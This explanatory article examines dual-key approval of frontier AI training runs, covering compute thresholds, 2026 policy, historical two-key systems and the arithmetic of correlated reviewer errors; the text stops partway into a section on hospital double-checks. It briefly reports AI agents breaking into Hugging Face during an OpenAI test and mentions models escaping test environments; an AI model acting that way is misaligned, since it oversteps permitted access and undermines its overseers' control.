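# Dual-key approval of frontier AI training runs by national and international regulators

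## What dual-key approval is and where it stands

Dual-key approval is a rule that an activity may start only if two separate authorities each permit it. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it would require a developer to get permission from both its national regulator and an international body before starting a frontier training run. A frontier training run is a computation that produces or substantially extends one of the most capable models of its time. Dual-key approval loosely resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which forbids anyone to handle a weapon alone. As of December 2026 no government has adopted it for AI, so anyone drafting or judging such a rule has to rely on proposals and on the record of older regimes in other fields.

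An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training as the model is exposed to data. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps in the training run. (Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second.) *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so an estimate also needs a utilisation rate, the share of the rated speed that they reach in practice.

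Take a firm in State A that wants to use 500,000 chips, each as fast as an Nvidia H100, for 100 days. At 990 teraFLOP/s (990 trillion operations per second) per chip and 40% utilisation, the run comes to

500,000 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is roughly 85 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

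A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reporting above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The State A firm would cross the European threshold about 14 hours into its run and the former American one on the sixth day.

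### Two keys, four outcomes

The home regulator, or national key, is the authority of the state with jurisdiction over the developer or the data centre. Belfield's version of national regulation covers systems trained on a state's territory and systems trained by companies headquartered there, so a State A firm that builds its data centre in State B could face two home regulators. A treaty has to settle which of them holds the key. In the example, both the firm and its chips are in State A. The international body, or international key, is a treaty organisation or a council of states.

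| Home regulator | International body | Result | The case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The run may start | Both reviewers accept the plan |
| Yes | No | The run may not start | State A wants the run; the international body refuses it |
| No | Yes | The run may not start | State A refuses, and an international yes cannot override it |
| No | No | The run may not start | Both reviewers reject the plan |

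State A keeps its full power to refuse a run and loses only the power to permit one on its own. The rule exists for cases where the national regulator approves a run and the international regulator refuses it. These cases will also cause most of the trouble, since the refusal costs a national firm money and may help its foreign rivals.

Several weaker or different arrangements have similar names. A notification rule, such as the one in Executive Order 14110, requires the firm to inform an authority but then lets it proceed. A consultation rule requires the decision-maker to ask for an opinion and wait for it, but not to follow it. Neither rule gives the body being informed or consulted the power to refuse a run. If an international body alone licensed runs, it would have that power, but the national regulator would have no part in the decision, and few states with an AI industry would sign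 a treaty setting up such a body.

The most serious alternative is to certify whole jurisdictions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation check whether a state's rules and enforcement meet a common standard, and that other states restrict AI-related trade with states that fail. Belfield's similar scheme would bar states without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. Under certification, no foreign official sees the State A firm's file, which protects trade secrets and removes the chance to veto a competitor's project. However, nobody outside State A can stop a generally competent regulator there from making one very bad decision. Dual-key approval provides that check, but it is slower, requires more disclosure and is more exposed to politics.

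Approval before training is a fairly common idea among people who design treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals for enforcing or verifying international AI agreements and found that four included approval by some authority before training. Two draft agreements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, set out their rules as treaty articles. But requiring approval leaves open how many authorities must give it, and most of the literature focuses more on detecting violations than on how two reviewers would share a decision. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on development as well as deployment can take a form that outsiders can verify and audit. Dual-key approval depends on this, because an international regulator's refusal means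 little if nobody abroad can tell whether the run went ahead.

### Why ask before training

Most AI oversight applies when a model is released. Requiring approval before training is more intrusive because it can stop a developer from making a model, not just from selling it.

The risk of theft is one reason to require approval before training rather than at release. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them has the model. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels drawn up by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, but not the intelligence service of a leading state. Regulators who review a run before training can require security measures before the files exist, whereas by the time of a release review the files have been in the data centre for weeks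 or months.

A model can also do damage before anyone releases it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test by OpenAI, as Aguirre recounts in *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI. A firm may also use a model in-house without ever releasing it. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an American approval regime modeled on aircraft certification, lists unapproved internal use among the five main obstacles to its scheme.

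AI models are also harder to recall than physical products. *Certified Safe* retells the drug disaster of 1937, when the US Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, but the inspectors recovered the remaining 234 gallons. They could not have done this with a model file, because no inspection can prove that the last copy is gone. Refusing approval after training is harder still because the firm has already spent so much. The State A run uses 1.2 billion chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the firm would have spent $2.4 billion before a release regulator reached a decision, and it would press very hard for approval.

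Reviewers would have to judge a plan, because before training there is no model to test. Belfield, who favours regulation, concedes that developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, or even deployed it. Developers can forecast a model's prediction error reasonably well from scaling laws, which relate that error to the compute used in training. But scaling laws are much less useful for predicting whether the model will be able to design a pathogen or break out of a test environment.

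Compute is a poor substitute for the missing test. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk because some very large models may be harmless and some smaller ones dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. They would use a threshold as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look, and generally not to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. On that view, a FLOP count can trigger a review of the State A firm by the two reviewers but can't determine whether they should approve its training run.

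*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) goes further. It argues that thresholds tied to pretraining, the large initial run on general data, become less effective as developers find other ways to raise capability, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The essay relied partly on reports that pretraining had stalled, which are now out of date because pretraining has since improved quickly. Its concern about other methods still holds, and it affects which computation should count toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler wanted to count pretraining alone, arguing that later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. A recital of the EU's AI Act counts all the computation used to raise a model's capabilities before deployment. Treaty drafters should now follow the recital, because otherwise a firm could keep its pretraining just under the threshold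 and do the rest of the work afterwards without approval.

The usual reply to the objection is that the approval before training need not be the last. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator grant a "Training Authorization" based on the model's specification, a timetable, a forecast of how its capabilities will develop, and proof that agreed safety and security measures are in place. The developer would then estimate capabilities at checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved part-way through the run, to check whether progress is as predictable as the forecast assumed. If the State A firm had to pause at 10^26 FLOP, the reviewers would have a real model to examine within a week, with 94% of the computing still to come.

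This answers much of the objection, but each checkpoint that needs two signatures can delay training and leave half a million chips idle. Checkpoints also come too late to protect against theft, because a partly trained model can already be stolen. Approval before training therefore makes most sense as a decision about what reviewers can know in advance: how well the firm guards its data centre, how it will contain and test the model, and at what point it has promised to stop. Reviewers can assess what the model can do only after it exists.

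### Law and diplomacy in December 2026

The national half of dual-key approval does not appear to exist yet. No law in the United States or the European Union requires a permit to start a training run, and nothing public suggests that any other government requires one. An early draft of a Chinese AI law, cited by Heim and Koessler, used training compute as one criterion for "critical AI" that would need stronger safeguards.

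The EU comes closest to having a standing regulator for frontier models. Providers of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. These powers are substantial, but a developer can train a model before facing them.

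American policy differs between text and practice. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order expressly rules out any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting regime. Yet in the same month the administration in effect restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) uses the same phrase and notes that the government had still not published its framework in October. Conner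 also asks whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an international reviewer could not test an American checkpoint. The June measures concerned finished models rather than training runs.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with the president on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor hired by the developer can report a problem but cannot forbid a training run.

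No international body has the authority to approve frontier training runs either. The United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026 for a dialogue on AI governance. It also has a 40-member scientific panel, but Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs deliberately declined to make policy recommendations. China is building a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed its founding agreement, but Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

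The strongest call for new controls came on September 21, 2026, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. Its first signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not among them. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The power to convene states is much weaker than the power to refuse a training run. Aguirre notes that in the same week President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre demands that each country set its own licensing requirements, both before development and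 before release.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. Their presidents agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue, and the first session took place within their trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and planned another round for November, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing models too, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, just after the United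 States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China.

Shared test methods and an incident channel would help an international reviewer, but neither government has agreed to let anyone abroad approve its training runs. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports one Chinese condition, which Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, set out in May: China would exchange evaluation methods reciprocally, but would not join a technology-review framework that the United States had defined alone. The two countries' consent matters more than that of all the signatories of the September call combined. According to UN panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so State A would be one of the two in most real cases.

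## What earlier two-key systems were built to do

Armed forces have used two-key rules since the 1950s for several different purposes. American Minuteman missile crews, the British and American officers in charge of Thor missiles in England, and the UN and NATO commanders in Bosnia all needed someone else's agreement before they could act. The second person's decision differed in each case, as did the harm if that person did nothing.

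### Minuteman crews and the genuine order

The Minuteman is an American intercontinental ballistic missile. The US Air Force puts two officers on duty in each launch control centre so that nobody can launch a missile alone, whether by accident or out of malice. When an order arrives, the crew works through a fixed sequence:

1. The officers open a safe that has two locks. Each of them can open only one.
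2. They take out a sealed envelope with a verification code inside and compare it with the code in the order.
3. If both agree that the order is valid, each puts a launch key into a slot. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.
4. They turn the keys at the same time.
5. A crew in another control centre verifies the order and turns its own two keys. Only then do the missiles launch.

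A rogue officer would therefore need three accomplices, and a forger would need the code. But the procedure does not protect against a genuine but terrible order. The president can order a launch alone, and the crew has no step at which to ask whether the order is wise. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

Missile crews authenticate an order without judging its merits. They can read the right answer off a piece of paper, so two honest officers will nearly always agree. Regulators who review a training run have to weigh evidence about security, containment and likely capabilities, and can easily disagree even when both are honest. Disagreement in a launch control centre means that something has gone wrong, but under dual-key approval the second key is there for cases where the regulators disagree. A treaty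 therefore needs rules for handling disagreement, which missile crews have never needed.

Authentication still has a place in an AI treaty. Once both reviewers have approved the State A firm's plan, someone has to check that the run about to start is the one they approved, in the same data centre, with no more than 500,000 chips and with the promised security measures in place. Two inspectors could do this quickly if the permit lists things they can count or see. The treaty should keep this check separate from the decision to approve the run, because otherwise an inspector who disagreed with that decision could reopen it just before the run starts.

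The Air Force also requires each member of a pair to know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. The same requirement makes sense for training runs, because an international inspector who can't read a computing cluster's logs could sign an approval but couldn't check it.

### Thor and the consent of two governments

Thor was an American missile with a range of about 2,800 km, so it could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England but not from the United States. President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Macmillan agreed in March 1957 to station such missiles in Britain. The first Thor arrived in August 1958. Under Project Emily, the Royal Air Force (RAF) eventually operated 60 of them at 20 stations, and it disbanded the force in 1963. The 1.44-megaton warheads stayed in American custody because US law did not allow the government to hand nuclear weapons to an ally.

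The British and American governments kept the warheads with the missiles and divided the launch between two officers. The RAF officer's key started the missile, and the American officer's key armed the warhead. With this arrangement, the missiles could be made operational in 15 minutes. The simplest form of custody would have been to keep all the warheads in a guarded store at one base, RAF Lakenheath in Suffolk, but preparation would then have taken up to 57 hours, and a Soviet strike could have destroyed the missiles long before they were ready. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the RAF brought 59 of the 60 missiles to readiness.

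Britain needed American consent under either plan. Stationing the person who could give that consent next to the missile, and doing all the other work beforehand, saved time. An international AI regulator could copy this by posting inspectors at large data centres and examining a firm's security while the firm is still installing its chips. It could not copy the 15-minute timing, because that covered only the launch drill and excluded the time London and Washington would have taken to decide.

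The British and American officers who held the keys to the missiles did not assess anything either. Each key represented one government's consent, which that government could withhold for any reason or none. The two governments disagreed about the purpose of the missiles, which the British saw as a step towards an independent nuclear deterrent and the Americans as an addition to their own Strategic Air Command. The arrangement did little harm between allies with a common enemy. The United States has kept a comparable right of consent over what other countries do with nuclear fuel it supplied.

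An international body's key is different because the treaty's members would expect it to refuse a run on grounds set out in the treaty, and to say which. If the drafters leave the grounds out, the council's key will work like Thor's, and any majority could withhold it from a competitor. An agreement letting the United States and China each stop the other's training runs would be even closer to Thor, but without the alliance that made Thor workable.

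### Locks inside the weapon

The Thor missile relied on an American officer guarding a key, whereas a permissive action link is a coded lock built into the weapon system that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the right code. American officials wanted these locks because many of their warheads were on allied bases in Europe. They considered some allies, particularly West Germany and Turkey, unstable, and they expected Soviet troops to overrun parts of West Germany early in a war. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe. One early mechanical version let commanders split the code between two people so that neither knew all of it. Later versions shut down after a few wrong entries.

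The armed forces resisted the locks because they feared losing their independence and thought a faulty lock might disable a warhead in a crisis. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that Strategic Air Command got around the locks by setting the Minuteman codes to eight zeros, and that crews had to confirm the zeros as part of their launch checklists until 1977. The Air Force told a congressional committee that no such code had ever been used to enable a Minuteman, but did not quite deny that the locks were set that way. If Blair was right, the people who found the second control a nuisance made it ineffective while leaving the locks in place. Drafters of an AI treaty should assume that some operators will try the same, and should specify who sets the codes and who may see them.

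Ukraine's experience shows how strong such a lock can be when the other side actually holds the code. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but could not use it, because Russia controlled the codes and the command system. Engineers who propose cryptographic locks for AI chips similarly want to separate possession from use.

Without some such device, an international regulator can refuse a training run but cannot physically prevent it, because the State A firm has its own chips, electricity and data. The RAF, by contrast, could not have launched an armed Thor missile against American wishes, so nobody had to write penalties for trying.

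### The UN and NATO in Bosnia

Of the military examples, the Bosnian case is closest to dual-key approval of training runs, because an international organisation held one key and the key-holders had to judge the merits. During the war of 1992 to 1995, UN peacekeepers delivered aid and had a mandate to deter attacks on six "safe areas", while NATO aircraft patrolled overhead. General Rupert Smith, who worked on the arrangements in London and later commanded the UN force in Bosnia, told a conference in The Hague that any staff college would expel an officer who proposed putting two forces under different political controls into the same space (transcript, *International Decision Making in the Age of Genocide*, 2015). Governments did so anyway, and used the dual key to tie the two forces together.

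NATO's governing council approved the details on 9 August 1993. The UN Secretary-General had to authorise the first use of air power. After that, the UN Force Commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe both had to agree to an air strike, each acting with authority from his own side. The UN insisted on distinguishing air strikes, which served wider military or political ends, from close air support, which protected peacekeepers under attack.

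The United Nations' *Srebrenica Report* (1999) recounts that NATO and the UN disagreed almost at once about the purpose of the dual-key arrangement. NATO wanted to force the Bosnian Serbs to lift the siege of Sarajevo, while UN officials worried about Serb reprisals against their lightly armed troops. *Responsibility of Command* (Bucknam, 2003) traces much of the quarrel to commanders who were each trying to accomplish a mission without exposing their own people to pointless risk. The Bosnian Serbs could easily retaliate against the peacekeepers, and their threats to do so soon held back NATO's aircraft.

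The UN and NATO could sometimes act effectively under a two-key system. In February 1994, after a mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market, NATO gave both sides ten days to withdraw their heavy weapons or put them under UN control. Most of the weapons moved, and NATO did not have to bomb. Akashi credited the common position of the UN and NATO. In *International Decision Making in the Age of Genocide*, Rupert Smith agreed that the system had started well but said the Serbs learned how to work around it.

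#### Srebrenica, July 1995

Bosnian Serb forces attacked the safe area of Srebrenica on 6 July 1995. About 2,000 Serb soldiers with tanks and artillery faced a Dutch battalion with 150 fighting men. A request for air support had to go from the battalion to a UN sector headquarters in Tuzla, then to Sarajevo, then to Zagreb, where the Force Commander and Akashi had their offices. The United Nations report reconstructs what happened to the requests:

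| Time | Request | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July, early afternoon | Close air support for an observation post under tank fire | Tuzla approved it; Sarajevo discouraged it |
| 8 July, early afternoon | Close air support for the same post | Sarajevo discouraged it again; Serb troops took the post |
| 9 July, evening | Written request with target information | Zagreb kept it as a standing request |
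| 10 July, about 18:30 | Close air support as Serb infantry appeared above the town | Tuzla and Sarajevo approved it; the Force Commander put it off until morning |
| 11 July, from about 07:45 | Close air support | It reached Zagreb at about 11:00; Akashi approved air support at 12:17 |

Early on 11 July the Dutch soldiers sat in their bunkers, expecting massive air strikes that nobody had ordered. Their superiors were waiting for word that the Serbs had resumed the attack. The morning's request for air support may have been delayed by half an hour because a staff officer found it incomplete, it was on the wrong form or the fax line was down. NATO aircraft that had been in the air since 06:00 flew back to Italy to refuel. Serb troops raised their flag in the town at 14:07. At about 14:40 two aircraft dropped two bombs. The Serbs then threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees,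 the Dutch defence minister asked for the bombing to stop, and Akashi called it off. Over the following days Serb forces executed thousands of men and boys.

NATO refused none of the requests in this sequence. The early ones never reached NATO because UN staff in Sarajevo turned them down by telephone, believing that air power was a last resort. On 9 July an aide in Zagreb could accurately say that no request had come in. When a member of the Security Council asked for a chronology the next day, the Secretariat's representative had no clear answer. A treaty for AI should therefore specify who within each authority may refuse an application and require that person to do so in writing, so that a junior official cannot exercise the veto without leaving a record.

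#### How far the dual key was to blame

Admiral Leighton Smith, who held the NATO key, blamed the UN, which held the other. On retiring, he told an interviewer that he had telephoned UN commanders over several days to ask for air strikes and that the UN had blocked them (RFE/RL, 1996). Participants at the Hague conference agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response, according to the rapporteur's report (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015).

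The United Nations report emphasizes attitudes more than procedure. Secretary-General Kofi Annan, who wrote it, had headed UN peacekeeping at the time and included himself among the officials who were "deeply reluctant" to use air power. They feared that the UN would appear to have joined the war, that bombing would disrupt aid, and that the Serbs would take revenge on peacekeepers. They also feared that once they had turned the key on, they might not be able to turn it off. Annan concluded that they had been wrong to declare their reluctance so publicly and so often. He also blamed the Security Council for creating safe areas without a credible force to defend them.

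Quicker approval might not have saved the town. On 9 July the Dutch commander, who had asked for air support earlier, advised that using it fully was no longer feasible because Serb artillery would respond with a barrage. Late on 10 July he wanted the aircraft ready for the morning, not before. The argument has gone on for decades. *De val van Srebrenica* (2016), which the research institute NIOD produced at the Dutch cabinet's request, re-examined the decisions on air support.

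The UN was already reluctant to bomb, and the dual key let it block air strikes. If NATO alone had held the key, Leighton Smith would probably have bombed earlier. The UN had a real reason to want a veto, because its peacekeepers were within the Serbs' reach and would have faced any retaliation. Better procedures can't remove this kind of conflict. If State A's regulator is accountable for national prosperity and the international body only for catastrophes, they will judge the same file differently.

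#### The same two keys in August

Seven weeks later the UN and NATO both turned their keys within a day. After Srebrenica fell, NATO's council had decided on 25 July that strikes to defend the safe area of Goražde could go ahead if the UN and NATO military commanders agreed, and on 1 August it extended this to other safe areas. The Secretary-General transferred the UN's authority to the Force Commander, removing civilian officials from the decision. Akashi had objected that the new arrangement made air strikes practically automatic.

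On 28 August mortar fire killed 37 people in and around the same Sarajevo market. The Force Commander was away on personal business, so the key had passed to Rupert Smith in Sarajevo. He waited until a UN detachment had left Serb-held territory, where the Serbs could have taken it hostage, and turned his key at about 20:00, about nine hours after the attack. He did not consult his UN superiors or the countries that had supplied the troops. According to the United Nations report, the Secretariat learned of the decision six hours later. NATO's bombing campaign, Operation Deliberate Force, began at 03:00 on 30 August.

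Handing the key to soldiers made the decision quicker. It is harder to tell how much of the change this explains, because governments had also hardened their position after Srebrenica and the UN had spent two months moving its troops out of the Serbs' reach. Chance played a part too, since Rupert Smith was on leave when his staff discouraged the first requests in July, and he held the key in August only because his superior was absent. An AI treaty could copy the useful part of this arrangement by having governments settle the criteria in advance and leave individual decisions to technical staff. This would weaken political control, as it did in Bosnia, where by 6 September NATO was bombing targets in the far north and UN officials in New York were asking who had authorised it.

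Under the August arrangement, stopping the strikes also needed two keys, because they were to continue until both commanders judged that the threat to Sarajevo had ended. Akashi told the Bosnian Serb leader that UN officials were in no position to halt the operation. A training run, by contrast, should pause if either reviewer withdraws consent on grounds the treaty allows. If the only provision is that a run "requires the approval of both authorities", it is unclear what happens when one of them changes its mind partway through.

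Bosnia is a poorer guide to the harm a refusal can do. If a Minuteman crew wrongly holds back, the missile stays in its silo, and in peacetime nobody is worse off. At Srebrenica, the people who needed protection were under fire while officials deliberated, and a later approval could not help them. Most training runs are much closer to the missile case. A refusal costs the State A firm money and delays whatever good the model might do, but the reviewers can still approve the run next month. The missile comparison no longer holds if State A wants the model to defend hospitals and power grids against attacks that have already begun. In that case, reviewers who must give reasons for a refusal should also have to say who will be exposed in the meantime, and for how long.

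## Deciding whether a second approval will catch more mistakes

An international body will catch fewer of the national regulator's mistakes than its founders hope if both reviewers overlook the same things, or if each is less careful because the other is also checking.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways for firms to organise decision-makers who sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, several units decide separately, so one can approve a project that another has rejected. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

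Dual-key approval works like a two-level hierarchy because both regulators must approve a training run, although neither ranks above the other. National regulation alone looks more like a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, because a firm that State A refuses might build its next data centre in State B and apply there.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

The error rates in this arithmetic are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often regulators misjudge training runs, because no regulator has had to decide whether to approve one.

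Suppose that State A's regulator and the international body each miss 20% of dangerous runs. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangerous runs, so requiring both approvals would reduce the share permitted from 20% to 4%.

Real reviewers' errors are rarely independent. The general formula adds a term for correlation:

P(both miss) = m1m2 + r × √(m1(1 − m1)m2(1 − m2))

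Here m1 and m2 are the two miss rates, and r is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally good reviewers always miss the same runs. With both miss rates at 20% and r = 0.5, the pair misses 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of dangerous runs. The international body's purpose is to catch the dangerous runs that State A's regulator missed, and it catches only 40% of those, although it catches 80% of all dangerous runs.

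Each reviewer may also work less carefully because the other exists. If each misses 35% of dangerous runs instead of 20%, and r is still 0.5, the pair misses about 23.6%, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 35% | Break-even miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 12.3% | 44.7% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
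| 0.5 | 12% | 23.6% | 30.6% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 29.3% | 24.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 35% | 20% |

The break-even rate is the miss rate at which two equally careless reviewers together let through as many dangerous runs as one reviewer who misses 20%. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, each can miss about 45% of dangerous runs before reaching that rate. The break-even rate falls to just under 25% when their errors are correlated at r = 0.75.

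Adding a second reviewer also means that more acceptable runs are wrongly refused. If each reviewer independently refuses 10% of acceptable runs, the pair stops 1 − 0.9² = 19% of them. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.5, this share falls to 14.5%, because the two reviewers more often refuse the same runs.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 applications are dangerous. One reviewer permits one dangerous run and refuses 9.5 acceptable ones. An independent second reviewer stops, on average, another 0.8 of a dangerous run and another 8.6 acceptable ones, or nearly 11 acceptable runs for each dangerous one. If r is 0.5 for both kinds of error, the second reviewer stops half as many of each and the ratio stays the same. Correlation therefore makes a second review less useful, though it takes just as much staff and time. Delaying eleven projects to stop one catastrophe may be justified, particularly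 if the firms can fix their plans and apply again, but it would not be if the danger were modest.

The case for a second key is stronger where firms can choose which national regulator to apply to. If two national regulators each independently miss 20% of dangerous runs, a firm that can try both gets a dangerous run approved 36% of the time. An international body that reviewed every application, and missed 20% independently of them, would cut this to about 7%.

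Reviewers' judgements can also be combined without requiring everyone to agree. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree when each extra evaluation costs something. With the same illustrative rates, three independent reviewers deciding by majority would permit 10.4% of dangerous runs and refuse 2.8% of acceptable ones. They would make fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer, and would refuse far fewer acceptable runs than the dual key. But a majority could outvote State A on a run in its own territory, which few governments would accept. A treaty could still use majority voting among the international body's technical panels.

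### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

If two regulators rely on the same file, its flaws affect both reviews. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test its product and the regulator bases its decision on the resulting data. In drug regulation, the firm submits these data in a massive dossier. If the State A firm's engineers forgot to test for a particular danger, neither regulator would find it in the dossier, however carefully they read. Drug regulators know most of the things that can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure them. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators of frontier AI have comparable knowledge.

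Reviewers may also share their tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that examines frontier models, agreed in May 2026 to work with its Australian counterpart on good evaluation practice. The next month, AISI began releasing parts of its evaluation software. Such cooperation improves the weaker partner's work and saves money. It probably lowers each institute's miss rate, but it also raises the correlation between their misses, because a flaw in a shared test affects everyone who runs it.

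Similar staffing is a less visible reason that both regulators might make the same mistake. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked for the same companies or learned from the same papers. If State A's regulator and the international body both recruit from this group, their experts will tend to worry about the same dangers and find the same arguments reassuring.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

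When regulators rely on another regulator's assessment instead of making their own, many approvals can amount to one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Aviation authorities in other countries then validated the American certificate, but under long-standing agreements they reviewed only selected topics and relied on the FAA for the rest.

Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand the software's final version. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities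 Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that the certification documents sent to the FAA contained no assessment of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Foreign regulators that relied on the FAA's work had the same gap in their own reviews.

Foreign regulators behaved differently once they used their own judgement about the Boeing 737 MAX. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did. The European Union's regulator ran its own test flights of the redesigned aircraft and cleared it in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA.

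Aviation authorities had good reason to rely on one another's findings, because doing so had worked well for decades and repeating every test would have been very expensive. An AI treaty would start without such a record. Its international body would probably have fewer staff than the American or Chinese regulator, so it would be tempted to rely heavily on their findings. If the treaty allows this, it should require the international body to list the findings it has adopted without checking, so that nobody mistakes them for independent second opinions.

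### Why reviewers become less careful

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, examined the same difficulty in protecting nuclear plants. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives three reasons why more guards might reduce security.

Adding guards can introduce a failure that affects the whole system at once, which engineers call a common-mode error. For example, each additional guard might secretly work for the attackers. Guards may also shirk through diffusion of responsibility, feeling less obliged to act because each expects someone else to notice an intruder. Finally, managers may overcompensate by taking bigger risks because they believe the larger force makes them safe.

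A second approval could add risk in three ways. The international body's staff would need to see the firm's security plans, so a spy on that staff could help a foreign government steal the model. Each regulator might leave an awkward question to the other. And a firm with two approvals might attempt a run that it would have considered too risky with one.

Sagan did not claim that extra guards never help. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The simulation shows that the mechanisms behind those two hypotheses can make a system worse, but not how often they do so in practice. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little to do with nuclear security and preferred to analyse the risks of an attack directly. This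 objection is weaker for AI regulators, because two regulators reviewing the same application are meant to back each other up, whereas guards at a plant have different posts and duties.

#### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals provide the best measurements of what a second checker adds. Many require two nurses to check a drug before giving it. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the right drug and dose alone, and primed if the first nurse passes on information that may influence the second, such as the answer.

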